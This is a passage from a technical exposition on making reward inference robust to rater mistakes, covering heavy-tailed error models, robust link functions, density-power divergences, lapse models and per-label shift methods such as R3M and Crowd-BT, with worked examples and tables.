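They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or deliberately weaken near-certain preferences. Accepting it may be reasonable for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, where a weaker preference would defeat that purpose. They consider weaker preferences better for a general-purpose model, which will encounter many comparisons that no rater has judged.

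## Heavy-tailed errors

Under Gaussian and logistic errors, a more extreme scalar rating always affects the inferred reward at least as much as a less extreme one. Under heavy-tailed errors, a rating's influence shrinks beyond a certain distance from the predicted rating, because the model treats very large errors as rare but plausible. Inference can therefore discard a badly wrong scalar rating without anyone flagging it. Heavy tails also limit the damage from wrong comparisons, but generally can't remove it.

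A distribution has heavy tails if the probability density of an error falls like a power of its size, instead of exponentially or faster. The usual choice is Student's t distribution:

$$f(e) \propto \left(1 + \frac{e^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The scale $s$ sets the typical size of an error, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom $\nu$ decrease. Setting $\nu = 1$ gives the Cauchy distribution, and a very large $\nu$ gives approximately the Gaussian.

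### How a posterior can reject a rating

Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed in 1961 that heavy tails make a posterior less sensitive to outliers. In 1973, Philip Dawid proved conditions under which an outlier's effect on the posterior disappears as the outlier becomes more extreme. Anthony O'Hagan published conditions that are easier to check in 1979.

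Dawid's conditions apply to an unknown such as the reward of a single item. In words, they are:

- Far from zero, the error density is almost flat, so moving a few points along the tail changes it by a negligible proportion.
- The density doesn't climb back up substantially further out.
- The rest of the evidence (the prior and the other ratings) has light enough tails to keep the posterior away from the outlier.

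The first condition matters most. Suppose a rating is 25.5 and the spread is 1. With Gaussian errors, this rating is 26 billion times more probable if the reward is 2 than if it is 1. With a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, it is only 1.28 times more probable, and the ratio approaches 1 as the rating becomes more extreme. With logistic errors, the ratio settles at about 2.7, so an extreme rating's influence is bounded but never vanishes.

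Another way to see the mechanism is to treat a t error as a Gaussian error whose variance is unknown and differs from rating to rating. A large error then suggests that this particular rating had a large variance, and the inference gives it less weight. If the current estimate misses a rating by $e$, the rating's expected weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + e^2/s^2}.$$

The most probable reward is the average of the ratings with these weights. The weights depend on the reward estimate, so an algorithm has to update the weights and the estimate in turn until both stop changing.

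### Example A with Student-t errors

Example A has five ratings that average 1.5 and a sixth rating of 25.5. The table shows how the estimate changes as the sixth rating varies, given a flat prior, a fixed spread of 1 and five degrees of freedom.

| Sixth rating | Posterior mean, Gaussian errors | Posterior mean, t errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
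| 10 | 2.92 | 1.68 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 |
| 255 | 43.75 | 1.51 |

Under t errors, the estimate peaks at about 1.84 when the sixth rating is a little above 4, then falls as the rating increases further. Moderately wrong ratings therefore distort the estimate most, and they could plausibly be mistaken for sound ones.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 with the rating of 25.5 and from about 0.5 to 2.5 without it, so its width doesn't reveal the suspect rating. A developer can find that rating by printing the weights, because the sixth rating has a weight of 0.01 and each of the others has a weight between 0.9 and 1.2.

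Heavy-tailed errors make the computation harder, because the posterior no longer has an exact formula. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) showed that Gibbs sampling makes the calculation simple. For t errors, the sampler draws a variance for each rating given the reward, then a reward given the variances, and repeats. Sampling is quick for one item but much slower for flexible reward models, as Altamirano and colleagues showed with their training times.

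### When the posterior has two peaks

When two sources conflict, Bayesian inference rejects one only if its tails are clearly heavier than the other's. Suppose that earlier evidence about an item centres on 1.5, a new rating is 25.5, and both have a spread of 1. If both have Gaussian tails, the posterior centres on 13.5, a value that neither source supports. If only the rating has heavy tails, the posterior stays near 1.5. If only the earlier evidence has heavy tails, the posterior moves to about 25.

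If both sources have t distributions with five degrees of freedom, the posterior has two equal peaks, at about 1.7 and 25.3. The density at each peak is about 450 times the density halfway between them. Two peaks appear whenever the sources are more than about 4.5 points apart.

This posterior shows the conflict, so it does well on the second test of failing safely. How well it does on the third depends on how the system uses it. The posterior mean is still 13.5, which hides the conflict. With Thompson sampling, the system would act half the time as if the item were worth about 25. A system that used a low percentile of the posterior would value the item at about 1.7.

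With several ratings on each side, the result depends on their credence, which is Andrade and O’Hagan's term for the power at which the tail of a density falls. A t rating has a credence of $\nu + 1$, and the credences of ratings that agree with each other add up. In example A, the five similar ratings have a total credence of 30, against 6 for the outlier, so the inference follows the five ratings and rejects the outlier.

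If the six ratings had split three against three, the posterior would again have had two peaks. If four raters had made the same mistake, the posterior would have rejected the two correct ratings. Giving a trusted rater lighter tails increases that rater's credence. An expert with 20 degrees of freedom has a credence of 21 and would prevail, in an extreme enough conflict, over three ordinary raters with a combined credence of 18. This helps when the expert is right, but it also means that a typing error by the expert can overrule three sound ratings.

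### Unknown spread and many outliers

These results assume a known spread. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that when the unknown parameter is the spread $\sigma$, the posterior rejects an outlier only partially. However far away the outlier is, it multiplies the posterior for $\sigma$ by $\sigma^{\nu}$, which favours larger values. Andrade and O'Hagan attribute the difference to how the unknown parameter enters the model. Adding a constant to an extreme error does not change its tail probability in the limit, but multiplying the error by a constant always does.

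In example A, this residual effect is enough to prevent rejection of the bad rating. When the reward and spread are both unknown, with the usual vague prior and five degrees of freedom, the limiting posterior exists only if there are at least seven sound ratings. Example A has only five sound ratings, so the posterior keeps widening as the sixth becomes more extreme, much as it does under Gaussian errors. Fixing the spread from other items, or using an informative prior for it, would avoid the problem.

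A steady stream of outliers also leaves a small error that more ratings don't remove. If one rating in a hundred is 24 points too high, a Gaussian estimate is off by 0.24 and the t estimate by about 0.003. If one in five is that far off, the t estimate is off by about 0.08. That error is still small, but after about a thousand ratings the 95% interval is narrow enough to exclude the true value.

The t distribution looks much worse in simulations from *Bayesian X-Learner* (Uehara, 2026). They concern the average effect of a treatment on an outcome, such as a marketing email's effect on spending. A machine-learning model first predicts the outcomes, and a Bayesian model then infers the effect from the corrected data. Each dataset had 1,000 people, and a chosen share of them had outcomes shifted by ten times the normal scale. The true effect was 2, and each setting had three datasets.

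With t errors, the average bias was 0.03 without outliers, 0.36 with 1% outliers, 5.8 with 5% and 24.8 with 20%. With 5% or 20% outliers, none of the 95% intervals contained the true effect. Uehara argues that each outlier's influence under a t model falls only in proportion to $1/e$, so the effects of many outliers can add up. Under the Welsch loss, an outlier's influence falls much faster, and the bias was only −0.02 with 20% outliers.

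But that comparison is uneven, because the successful Welsch version also used a robust method to predict the outcomes. With an ordinary squared-error prediction stage, the Welsch loss had a bias of 3.3 with 5% outliers, and it too missed the true effect in all three datasets. The prediction stage had already spread the errors to people whose own outcomes were sound. Since a t model with a known spread should tolerate 20% distant outliers in a simple average, the prediction stage probably caused much of the error. In reward inference, too, a heavy-tailed likelihood protects only the step that uses it. For example, if a developer first normalizes ratings by each rater's mean and standard deviation, a gross error can distort that rater's other scores before they reach the t model.

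Existing theory gives limited guidance for models as complex as a neural reward model. O'Hagan and Pericchi conclude from their review that the proofs of outlier rejection fall far short of covering models as complex as those routinely used in practice.

### Why comparisons are different

In a comparison, we see the rater's choice but not the error behind it. If $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, the rater chooses the worse item with probability $G(-m)$ when the margin is $m$. Statisticians call $G$ the link function. The logistic link gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the Gaussian link gives Thurstone's.

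With a Cauchy link, the probability of a wrong choice at a large margin is approximately

$$G(-m) \approx \frac{1}{\pi m} = \frac{1}{\pi w d}$$

for a single weight $w$ and a feature difference $d$. As evidence about $w$, only the factor $1/w$ matters, because $\pi$ and $d$ are the same for every candidate weight. A reversed label therefore has almost the same effect whether $d$ is 10 or 10,000. The effect stays bounded, but it doesn't fade. This is the partial rejection that Andrade and O'Hagan found for an unknown spread, and it has the same cause: the weight multiplies the feature difference instead of being added to it.

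Scalera, Iannario and Monti (2021), in *Robust link functions*, work out which links bound the influence of a label in models for choices and rating scales. As Momozaki and Nakagawa restate the result, influence on the weights is bounded exactly when

$$\left|\,u\,\frac{d}{du}\ln g(u)\right|$$

stays finite as $u$ goes to plus or minus infinity, where $g$ is the density of the error. For a Gaussian this quantity grows like $u^2$, and for a logistic distribution it grows like $|u|$, so neither link qualifies. For a t distribution it approaches $\nu + 1$, so a t link qualifies, and the bound is tighter when $\nu$ is small.

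Momozaki and Nakagawa then prove that no link makes the maximum-likelihood estimate redescending on an ordered rating scale. The reason is clearest for a rating in the middle of the scale, whose influence could fade to zero only if the quantity above approached zero. The density would then fall more slowly than any power of $u$, so the area under it would be infinite and it couldn't be a probability density. In a later paper, *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach* (2023), they prove the corresponding result for the posterior, which never becomes the one they would get without the outlier, even with the extremely heavy-tailed distributions that achieve full rejection in linear regression.

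Choices between two items allow an exception because they have no middle category. If the chance of a wrong choice falls only like $1/\ln m$, the pull of a reversed label fades to zero, but very slowly. At a weight of 2, raising the feature difference from 10 to a million reduces the pull by only a factor of about five. Such a link is already close to assuming a fixed chance of error on easy pairs.

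### Example B with a Cauchy link

In example B, the posterior under a Cauchy link peaks at a weight of 2.53 after the 100 ordinary labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Adding the reversed label lowers the peak to 2.32 whether the pair's feature difference is 10 or 100, and the two peaks differ only from the fourth decimal place onward. The drop is 0.28 of the original standard deviation, compared with 2.4 under the Bradley–Terry model.

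An ordinary wrong label on a pair with a feature difference of 1 would lower the peak to 2.34, so the gross error does barely more harm than an ordinary one.

Implosion is still possible in principle, but only at feature differences far larger than any real pair of answers has. A weight near zero makes the reversed label easy to explain but gives every ordinary label a probability of one half. As the feature difference grows, the posterior peak near 2.32 slowly loses height, and the peak near zero becomes taller than it at a feature difference of about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Most of the posterior probability would move to the peak near zero only at a feature difference roughly a hundred times larger, because that peak is very narrow.

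$\nu$ matters far more for comparisons than for scalar ratings. Five degrees of freedom were more than enough to reject the stray score in example A, but with the same setting in a comparison, the highest peak collapses at a feature difference of about 900. The pull of a reversed label approaches $\nu/w$, so each additional degree of freedom strengthens it.

The Cauchy link also makes better use of correct labels on easy pairs. When raters mislabel one of 100 easy pairs, each with a feature difference of 10, the Bradley–Terry weight falls despite the 99 correct labels. The Cauchy link predicts about one such mistake per hundred, so its weight rises slightly, from 2.53 to 2.58. If raters mislabel five of the 100, the Bradley–Terry weight falls to 0.38, which predicts only 59% correct choices on ordinary pairs. The Cauchy weight falls to 1.91, which still predicts 85%, compared with an actual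 rate of 88%.

This tolerance makes gross errors harder to spot. After the fit, the reversed label with a feature difference of 10 has a probability of 1.4% under the Cauchy link, so in a dataset of thousands of labels it would not stand out as it does under the Bradley–Terry model. If raters almost never fail on easy pairs, the Cauchy link also gives the wrong probabilities for sound labels. Momozaki and Nakagawa confirm that a wrong link can substantially bias the estimated weights, and they object to having to choose a link for its robustness instead of its fit.

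### Robust divergences

One alternative is to keep an ordinary link and give suspicious labels less weight. Iannario, Monti and colleagues do this in *Robust inference for ordinal response models* with estimators that bound each label's influence but are not redescending. Momozaki and Nakagawa report great difficulty getting the optimization to converge when they tried to implement this method and a similar one.

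Their own solution is to change how the fit scores each label. Maximum likelihood adds up the logarithms of the labels' probabilities, and the logarithm of a probability near zero is hugely negative. The density-power divergence replaces the logarithm with

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}f(y)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\sum_{y'} f(y')^{1+\alpha},$$

where $f(y)$ is the model's probability for the label and the sum runs over all possible labels. The first term approaches zero, not minus infinity, as a label becomes impossible. The second keeps the method from favouring overconfident models, so that it still finds the right weights when the data contain no outliers. The tuning constant $\alpha$ controls the robustness, and as it approaches zero the method turns back into maximum likelihood.

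Apart from a correction that comes from the second term, the new score multiplies a label's usual pull by $f(y)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the pull of the odd label in example B (feature difference 10) shrinks by a factor of about 21,000, and the label lowers the weight by only 0.0001. The same correct choices on ordinary pairs now lead to very different predictions, depending on the error model:

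| Error model in example B | No reversed label | Feature difference 10 | Feature difference 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 88% | 64% | 50% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| Cauchy | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Logistic with density-power score, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The percentages are the share of correct choices that each fitted model predicts on ordinary pairs. In the last row, the reversed label can't cause implosion at any feature difference, because fitting it improves the total score by at most $1/\alpha$, or 2, while a weight of zero worsens the score on the ordinary labels by about 21.

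The gamma divergence works similarly but divides $f(y)$ by a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions are. In Momozaki and Nakagawa's plots, it gives labels with moderate feature values less influence than the density-power divergence does, and the two agree at the extremes. For both, influence is bounded and redescending if $g(u)^{\alpha}u$ approaches zero in the tails for some $\alpha$ no larger than 1 (written $\gamma$ for the gamma divergence). Gaussian and logistic links meet this condition for any positive $\alpha$, but a Cauchy link needs an $\alpha$ above 0.5. Under these divergences, the advantage therefore shifts from heavy tails to lighter ones, which make the influence of a gross error vanish faster because the model gives the error a lower probability. Fujisawa and colleagues use a related divergence in Hölder-DPO, a training loss for language models.

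### Posteriors built on a divergence

A generalized posterior replaces the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with another score. With $R(w)$ for the total score of all the labels,

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\,e^{R(w)}.$$

Momozaki and Nakagawa prove that if the prior is proper, the posteriors from both divergences converge to the posterior without the outliers as those outliers become more extreme. In a simulation with a four-step rating scale, they measured how much each possible observation affected the posterior. Incoherent observations had a large effect with a Gaussian link, a small but lasting effect with a Cauchy link, and an effect close to zero with either divergence.

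These posteriors can be hard to compute. In a simulation with 200 observations and 20 features, a standard sampler produced highly correlated draws far from the true weights, and running it longer did not help. Momozaki and Nakagawa give the observations random importance weights, find the best-scoring parameters, and repeat with new importance weights. Each repetition gives one independent draw, and the draws approximate the posterior well in large samples. For very large datasets, *β-Cores* (Manousakas and Mascolo, 2020) builds a small weighted subset of the data that approximates the density-power posterior and leaves out most outliers. Ordinary Bayesian inference can then run on the subset.

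A generalized posterior can have the wrong width, because $R(w)$ is a score and not the logarithm of a probability. In example B without the reversed label, the density-power estimate equals the Bradley–Terry estimate, whose standard error is 0.31. But with $\alpha = 0.5$, the generalized posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.48 near its peak. Multiplying the score by a constant, called the learning rate, can correct the width. Uehara shows that when several weights are unknown, generally no single constant gives the right width for all of them.

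Too much robustness can also leave very large weights plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 12 dissenting labels on ordinary pairs rule out such weights, but a density-power score can treat all 12 as outliers. An enormous weight then gets 0.2% as much support as the best weight when $\alpha = 0.5$, and 24% when $\alpha = 1$. Because this support doesn't approach zero as the weight grows, a flat prior doesn't give a valid posterior, and a very wide prior leaves some probability on weights that would make the system pursue accuracy as if raters never disagreed. More data largely removes the problem, since with 1,000 ordinary labels in the same proportions, the 24% falls to less than one in a million.

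## Ordinary noise plus occasional lapses

A lapse model is the Bradley–Terry model plus a fixed chance of a random answer. This limits the evidence that any one label can provide, so a single reversed label has almost no effect on the inferred reward, even when the two items have very different features. This protection has little downside if the assumed lapse rate is small. If the assumed rate is much too high, the inferred weights are too large and can even become infinite.

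### A floor under the error rate

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With a lapse rate of $\ell$, the probability of preferring $a$ at a margin of $m$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

If $\ell$ is 0.1, this probability always lies between 5% and 95%, however large the margin.

Psychologists who study perception use a similar formula. When people report whether they saw a flash of light, they sometimes miss even the brightest flashes because they blinked or pressed the wrong key. A fitted curve that has to reach 100% becomes shallower to accommodate these misses, which distorts the estimate of how well people see. Researchers therefore let the curve level off slightly below 100% and call the gap the lapse rate.

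In 1988, Copas proposed a model for yes-or-no data in which a few responses are misrecorded. If each label has a probability $q$ of being recorded backwards, the formula above applies with $\ell = 2q$. Labels alone therefore can't distinguish 10% random answers from 5% reversed ones. Copas also noticed that outlier-resistant fits give larger coefficients than maximum likelihood, and example B shows the same pattern.

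### Whether later work kept the term

Christiano and colleagues list the 10% assumption among several changes they found helpful in early experiments. But none of the six variations in their published experiments removes it, so its contribution is unknown.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, estimated the lapse rate from data instead of fixing it. Their subjects compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid, where the van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers fitted three models of preference, each with and without a lapse rate, and tested them on held-out answers. They were surprised that including a lapse rate left each model's average loss unchanged to three decimal places (0.620, 0.573 and 0.548).

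This result is weak evidence about gross errors, because the researchers had already removed most of them. Of the 85 subjects who passed a test of understanding, 35 had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, and the researchers discarded all data from those 35. The remaining comparisons were also hard to predict (guessing gives a loss of 0.693), so even the best model was seldom confident enough for a 5% floor to matter.

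Developers of reward models for language models seem to have mostly dropped the lapse rate. Knox and colleagues describe the plain logistic formula as the standard assumption and cite early language-model papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Their list also includes the work of Christiano and colleagues, so it describes the core model and may omit modifications. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses plain Bradley–Terry to represent standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same loss and lists remedies for its weaknesses, such as length penalties and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, but no lapse rate.

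### Why a reversed label loses its influence

Under a lapse model, a label's pull on the weights is its usual Bradley–Terry pull multiplied by the probability that it was not a lapse. For a label that contradicts a margin of $m$, that probability is

$$P(\text{no lapse} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{(1-\ell)\,\sigma(-m)}{\ell/2 + (1-\ell)\,\sigma(-m)}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

As the margin $m$ grows, $\sigma(-m)$ falls exponentially while $\ell/2$ stays fixed, so a lapse becomes a far more likely explanation for the rating than ordinary noise. The rating's influence is its usual pull multiplied by the probability that it was not a lapse. The pull grows only in proportion to the feature difference, so the product falls to zero, and the influence is redescending.

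The floor also caps the penalty for a contradictory label at $\ln(2/\ell)$, or about 3 for a lapse rate of 10%. In example B, the Bradley–Terry penalty for the odd label was about 20 with a feature difference of 10 and 199 with a difference of 100.

With a 10% lapse rate, the 100 ordinary labels in example B put the weight at

$$\ln\frac{0.88-0.05}{0.95-0.88} = 2.47.$$

The odd label leaves this weight unchanged to at least eight decimal places. At this weight, a wrong label has the strongest pull when the feature difference is about 1.1. An ordinary mistake therefore does more harm than a gross error, and one more wrong label on an ordinary pair would lower the weight to 2.35.

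The posterior is just as wide with the odd label as without it, so a developer can't detect the label from the width. Sorting the labels by their probability of being a lapse will put the odd one at the top, because its probability is almost 100%, compared with 42% for each of the 12 wrong labels on ordinary pairs.

Several gross errors in the same direction can still overturn the estimate. The table shows how many reversed labels, each with a feature difference of 100, are needed to move the posterior's highest peak below zero.

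| Assumed lapse rate | Largest penalty for one label | Weight from the 100 ordinary labels | Reversed labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bradley–Terry) | no limit | 1.99 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 7.6 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 2% | 4.6 | 2.07 | 8 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.47 | 12 |

With a feature difference of 10 and a lapse rate of 10%, it takes 14. Even a lapse rate of 0.1% protects against an isolated error and hardly changes the weight.

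### Why the theorem on link functions doesn't apply

Momozaki and Nakagawa proved that no link gives redescending influence on a rating scale, but their proof covers only links that are cumulative distributions, which rise from 0 to 1. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, list this rise from 0 to 1 among the usual axioms for models of contests and point out that a lapse rate violates it. In their model, each contest is a game of pure chance with probability $\ell$ and a game of skill otherwise.

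A lapse model for a five-star scale would give every rating, including the middle ones, a probability of at least $\ell/5$. The theorem's models have no such minimum. With this minimum, a three-star rating is probably a lapse when the item's predicted reward is extreme, so the rating's influence shrinks. Adding lapses therefore gives redescending influence on a rating scale as well as in comparisons, without a heavy-tailed link.

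### The cost of assuming too many lapses

If raters never lapse and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the weight in example B should be 1.99. Assuming a 10% lapse rate raises it to 2.47, because lapses then account for some of the 12 mistakes and the inferred weight overstates how much raters care about factual errors. More ordinary labels in the same proportions would only narrow the posterior around 2.47. Inflating the reward also makes it larger relative to any penalty for leaving the starting model, so training can move the policy further from that model.

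The overestimate grows quickly as raters become more accurate:

| Correct labels out of 100 ordinary pairs | No lapses | Lapse rate 2% | Lapse rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| 88 | 1.99 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 94 | 2.75 | 2.92 | 4.49 |
| 97 | 3.48 | 3.87 | infinite |

A model with a 10% lapse rate predicts at least 5 mistakes in 100 ratings, so when raters make only 3, no finite weight fits best. Croux and colleagues showed that adding outliers can't make the weights grow without bound in ordinary logistic regression, but here it can happen even with no bad labels added.

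Very large weights can also remain plausible when the estimate is finite, as they do with a density-power score. In example B with a 10% lapse rate, the labels support an enormous weight 2.3% as strongly as the best one, so the posterior again needs a proper prior. With a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is 10, about 13% of the posterior lies above a weight of 5, where the Bradley–Terry model would put almost none of it. About one time in eight, a system using Thompson sampling would therefore act as if accuracy mattered at least twice as much as the best estimate implies. Ten times as many ordinary labels would remove nearly all of this tail.

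A lapse rate can also be too low. A very small one protects the estimate against isolated mistakes, but not against mistakes that keep occurring. Suppose raters judge 1,000 easy pairs with a feature difference of 10, in addition to the ordinary ones, and get ten wrong. A model with a lapse rate of 2% predicts ten mistakes, so the estimated weight stays at 2.07. With a rate of 0.1%, the combined penalty for the ten mistakes is large enough that a smaller weight fits better, and the estimate falls to about 0.5.

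### Separating the lapse rate from the reward scale

Ordinary pairs alone can't determine the lapse rate. If raters are right on 88% of pairs with a feature difference of 1, a weight of 1.99 with no lapses fits perfectly, as do a weight of 2.47 with 10% lapses and an infinite weight with 24% lapses. Every lapse rate between 0% and 24% has a weight that fits equally well.

Easy pairs help distinguish lapses from ordinary noise, because nearly all the mistakes on them are lapses. Five mistakes on 100 easy pairs suggest a lapse rate of about 10%, although with so few pairs the estimate could easily be off by four or five percentage points. The pairs must be known to be easy for a reason other than the fitted reward, such as a planted factual error. Otherwise, a neural reward model can fit surprising labels by shrinking the margins on those pairs, and the estimated lapse rate will be too low.

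Jerdee and Newman estimated both quantities together in 15 datasets on sports, games and social hierarchies. They measured scale by the depth of competition, which is the number of skill levels between two typical contestants. A contestant one level above another wins 73% of the time. Chess players on a public website had a depth of 1.17, compared with 13.19 for captive baboons. In sports and games, they found little evidence of luck beyond the upsets expected between closely matched contestants. Social hierarchies were deeper, and weak contestants in them often had a real chance of beating much stronger ones. In sparse datasets, the estimates depended partly on the prior for depth, and reward inference with few labels may have the same problem.

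Lapses can't explain some inconsistencies. With one true reward and a constant lapse rate, if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this rule on choices made by language models, such as which of two jokes was funnier. They rejected it in nearly every combination of model and task.

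Their alternative is a mixture of several preference orderings. Each ordering has its own lapse rate, because the models sometimes declined to choose or said they were picking at random. Chawla and colleagues warn that this mixture may not be identifiable. In tests on synthetic data, they recovered up to four orderings well, but not five. The same ambiguity could affect human ratings. If 5% of raters sincerely hold the opposite preference, the labels on easy pairs look just like those from a group with a 10% lapse rate.

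### A separate reliability for each demonstration

Instead of one lapse rate for the whole dataset, a model can estimate how reliable each judgement is. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, did this for rewards inferred from demonstrations. They assumed that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. An action's probability depends on its long-run value $Q$, multiplied by a reliability $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

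$$P(\text{action } a) = \frac{e^{\rho\,Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\rho\,Q(a')}}, \qquad \rho = e^{-\gamma^2}.$$

A reliability of zero makes all actions equally likely, so the demonstration carries no information about the reward. The hidden variable $\gamma$ has a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails. Most reliabilities therefore stay close to 1, but a few can fall close to 0. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

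1. Given the current reward, estimate the reliability of each demonstration.
2. Given those reliabilities, re-estimate the reward, with less weight on unreliable demonstrations.

The prior determines whether a bad choice's influence redescends. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$. Averaged over the Laplace prior, the chance of choosing the worse action falls roughly like $e^{-b\sqrt{\ln \Delta}}$ for some constant $b$, which is slower than any power of $\Delta$. The bad choice's influence then fades to zero as $\Delta$ grows, though far more slowly than under a fixed lapse rate. With a Gaussian prior on $\gamma$, the chance falls roughly like a power of $\Delta$, as it does with a t link, so the influence stays bounded but doesn't fade.

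The Laplace version also did better in experiments on simulated grid worlds. The researchers gave 10% of the routes an average reliability of 0.1 and the rest an average of 0.9. The Laplace version recovered the rewards more accurately and identified the bad routes better than the Gaussian version or a standard Bayesian method with no reliabilities. However, this was a favourable test because the simulated errors followed the model's own formula.

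They then used more than 3,000 taxi routes from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments, to infer how undesirable drivers considered each road. About 10% of the training routes came from empty taxis or from drivers making obvious detours. On held-out routes with passengers, the Laplace version again predicted the drivers' choices best. Drivers of empty taxis are looking for customers, not making mistakes, so this experiment mainly shows that the method can separate a minority with a different goal.

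In the grid-world tests, Zheng and colleagues used a single reliability value for each route, which might contain dozens of actions. A comparison label records only one choice, so its reliability can be estimated only from how well that choice fits the current reward estimate. If that estimate is already wrong, accurate labels will look unreliable.

### A separate shift for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction. Their method, R3M, adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the margin of label $i$, so that a large shift can explain a label the reward can't. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, a Stanford master's report from 2013, had used the same device for mislabelled data in general. R3M charges a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of shift, which keeps most shifts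 at zero. If $m_i$ is the current margin in favour of the answer that the rater chose, the best shift has an exact formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - m_i,\; 0\right\}.$$

Training alternates between computing the shifts and taking a gradient step on the reward, so it costs hardly more than ordinary training.

Once a label has a positive shift, its pull on the reward is $\lambda$ times the feature difference, so it grows with leverage and doesn't shrink as the label becomes more extreme. In example B with $\lambda = 0.5$, the 100 ordinary labels give a weight of 2.61, and the odd label with a feature difference of 10 lowers it to 1.95. This drop of 0.67 is almost as large as the 0.72 drop under Bradley–Terry. With a feature difference of 100, the weight falls just below zero, as it does under Bradley–Terry.

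The shifts expose the odd label in the milder case, where it needs a shift of about 19 and the ordinary wrong labels need about 2. In the extreme case, the odd label needs no shift because the weight has already moved to fit it.

The theory behind R3M is also weaker than it first appears. Bukharin and colleagues assume a finite set of prompts and answers, bounded rewards, and shifts that are bounded and affect at most $s$ of the $n$ labels. They prove that the squared error in the reward is then at most proportional to

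$$\frac{s + |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and possible answers. The guaranteed error goes to zero only if bad labels become a vanishing share of the data, so a steady contamination rate of 1% leaves some error permanently.

The theorem also sets the penalty so high that any shift would add more to the penalty than it would gain in fit. Every estimated shift is therefore zero, and the estimate matches an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with bounded rewards. The theorem shows that a few bad labels do limited harm in this setting, where no pair has unusual leverage, but it doesn't show that the shifts help.

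The experiments provide better evidence for the method. In one test, the researchers simulated gross errors by reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. They trained simulated robots on the inferred rewards and measured their performance as a percentage of that achieved by training on the true reward.

| Task | Method | 6.25% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
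|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bradley–Terry | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R3M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R3M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Bradley–Terry | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R3M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine settings, but most of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Neither method performed well when 25% of the labels were reversed. The researchers chose the settings by how well the resulting policies performed, which would be harder for a developer who doesn't know the true reward.

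For language models, they added the shifts to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two datasets of human preferences. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the answers with those of the starting model. Adding the shifts raised the win rate over ordinary DPO's from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries, a gain of about 35 of 800 test prompts in each case. On summaries, removing suspect pairs and retraining did slightly better, at 62.6%, but took twice as much computation.

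About 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels received a shift. A lower penalty would give more labels a shift, so these percentages are not estimates of the error rate. Claude 3 agreed with the shifted labels less often than with the others, which suggests that the shifts pick out at least some real mistakes.

### What raters' identities add

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can estimate reliability from many labels at once. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, gives each rater $k$ a quality $\eta_k$:

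$$P_k(a \succ b) = \eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is a lapse model with a separate rate of $2(1-\eta_k)$ for each rater. A rater with a quality of 0.5 has no influence, and below 0.5 the model treats each label as evidence for the opposite preference. A careful rater's mistakes do more damage because the model assigns them a lower probability. The maximum penalty for a gross error is 6.9 for a rater with a quality of 0.999, compared with 3.0 for one with a quality of 0.95.

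Overlapping labels can reveal who is careless even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two raters are right 90% of the time and a third is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first two will agree on 82% of pairs, and each will agree with the third on 58%. If $A_{ij}$ is the rate at which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, and $p_i$ is the accuracy of rater $i$, then

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

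Three raters give three such equations, which are enough to recover all three accuracies if most raters do better than chance. If the raters all struggle with the same difficult pairs, their errors are not independent, and the estimated accuracies will be too high.

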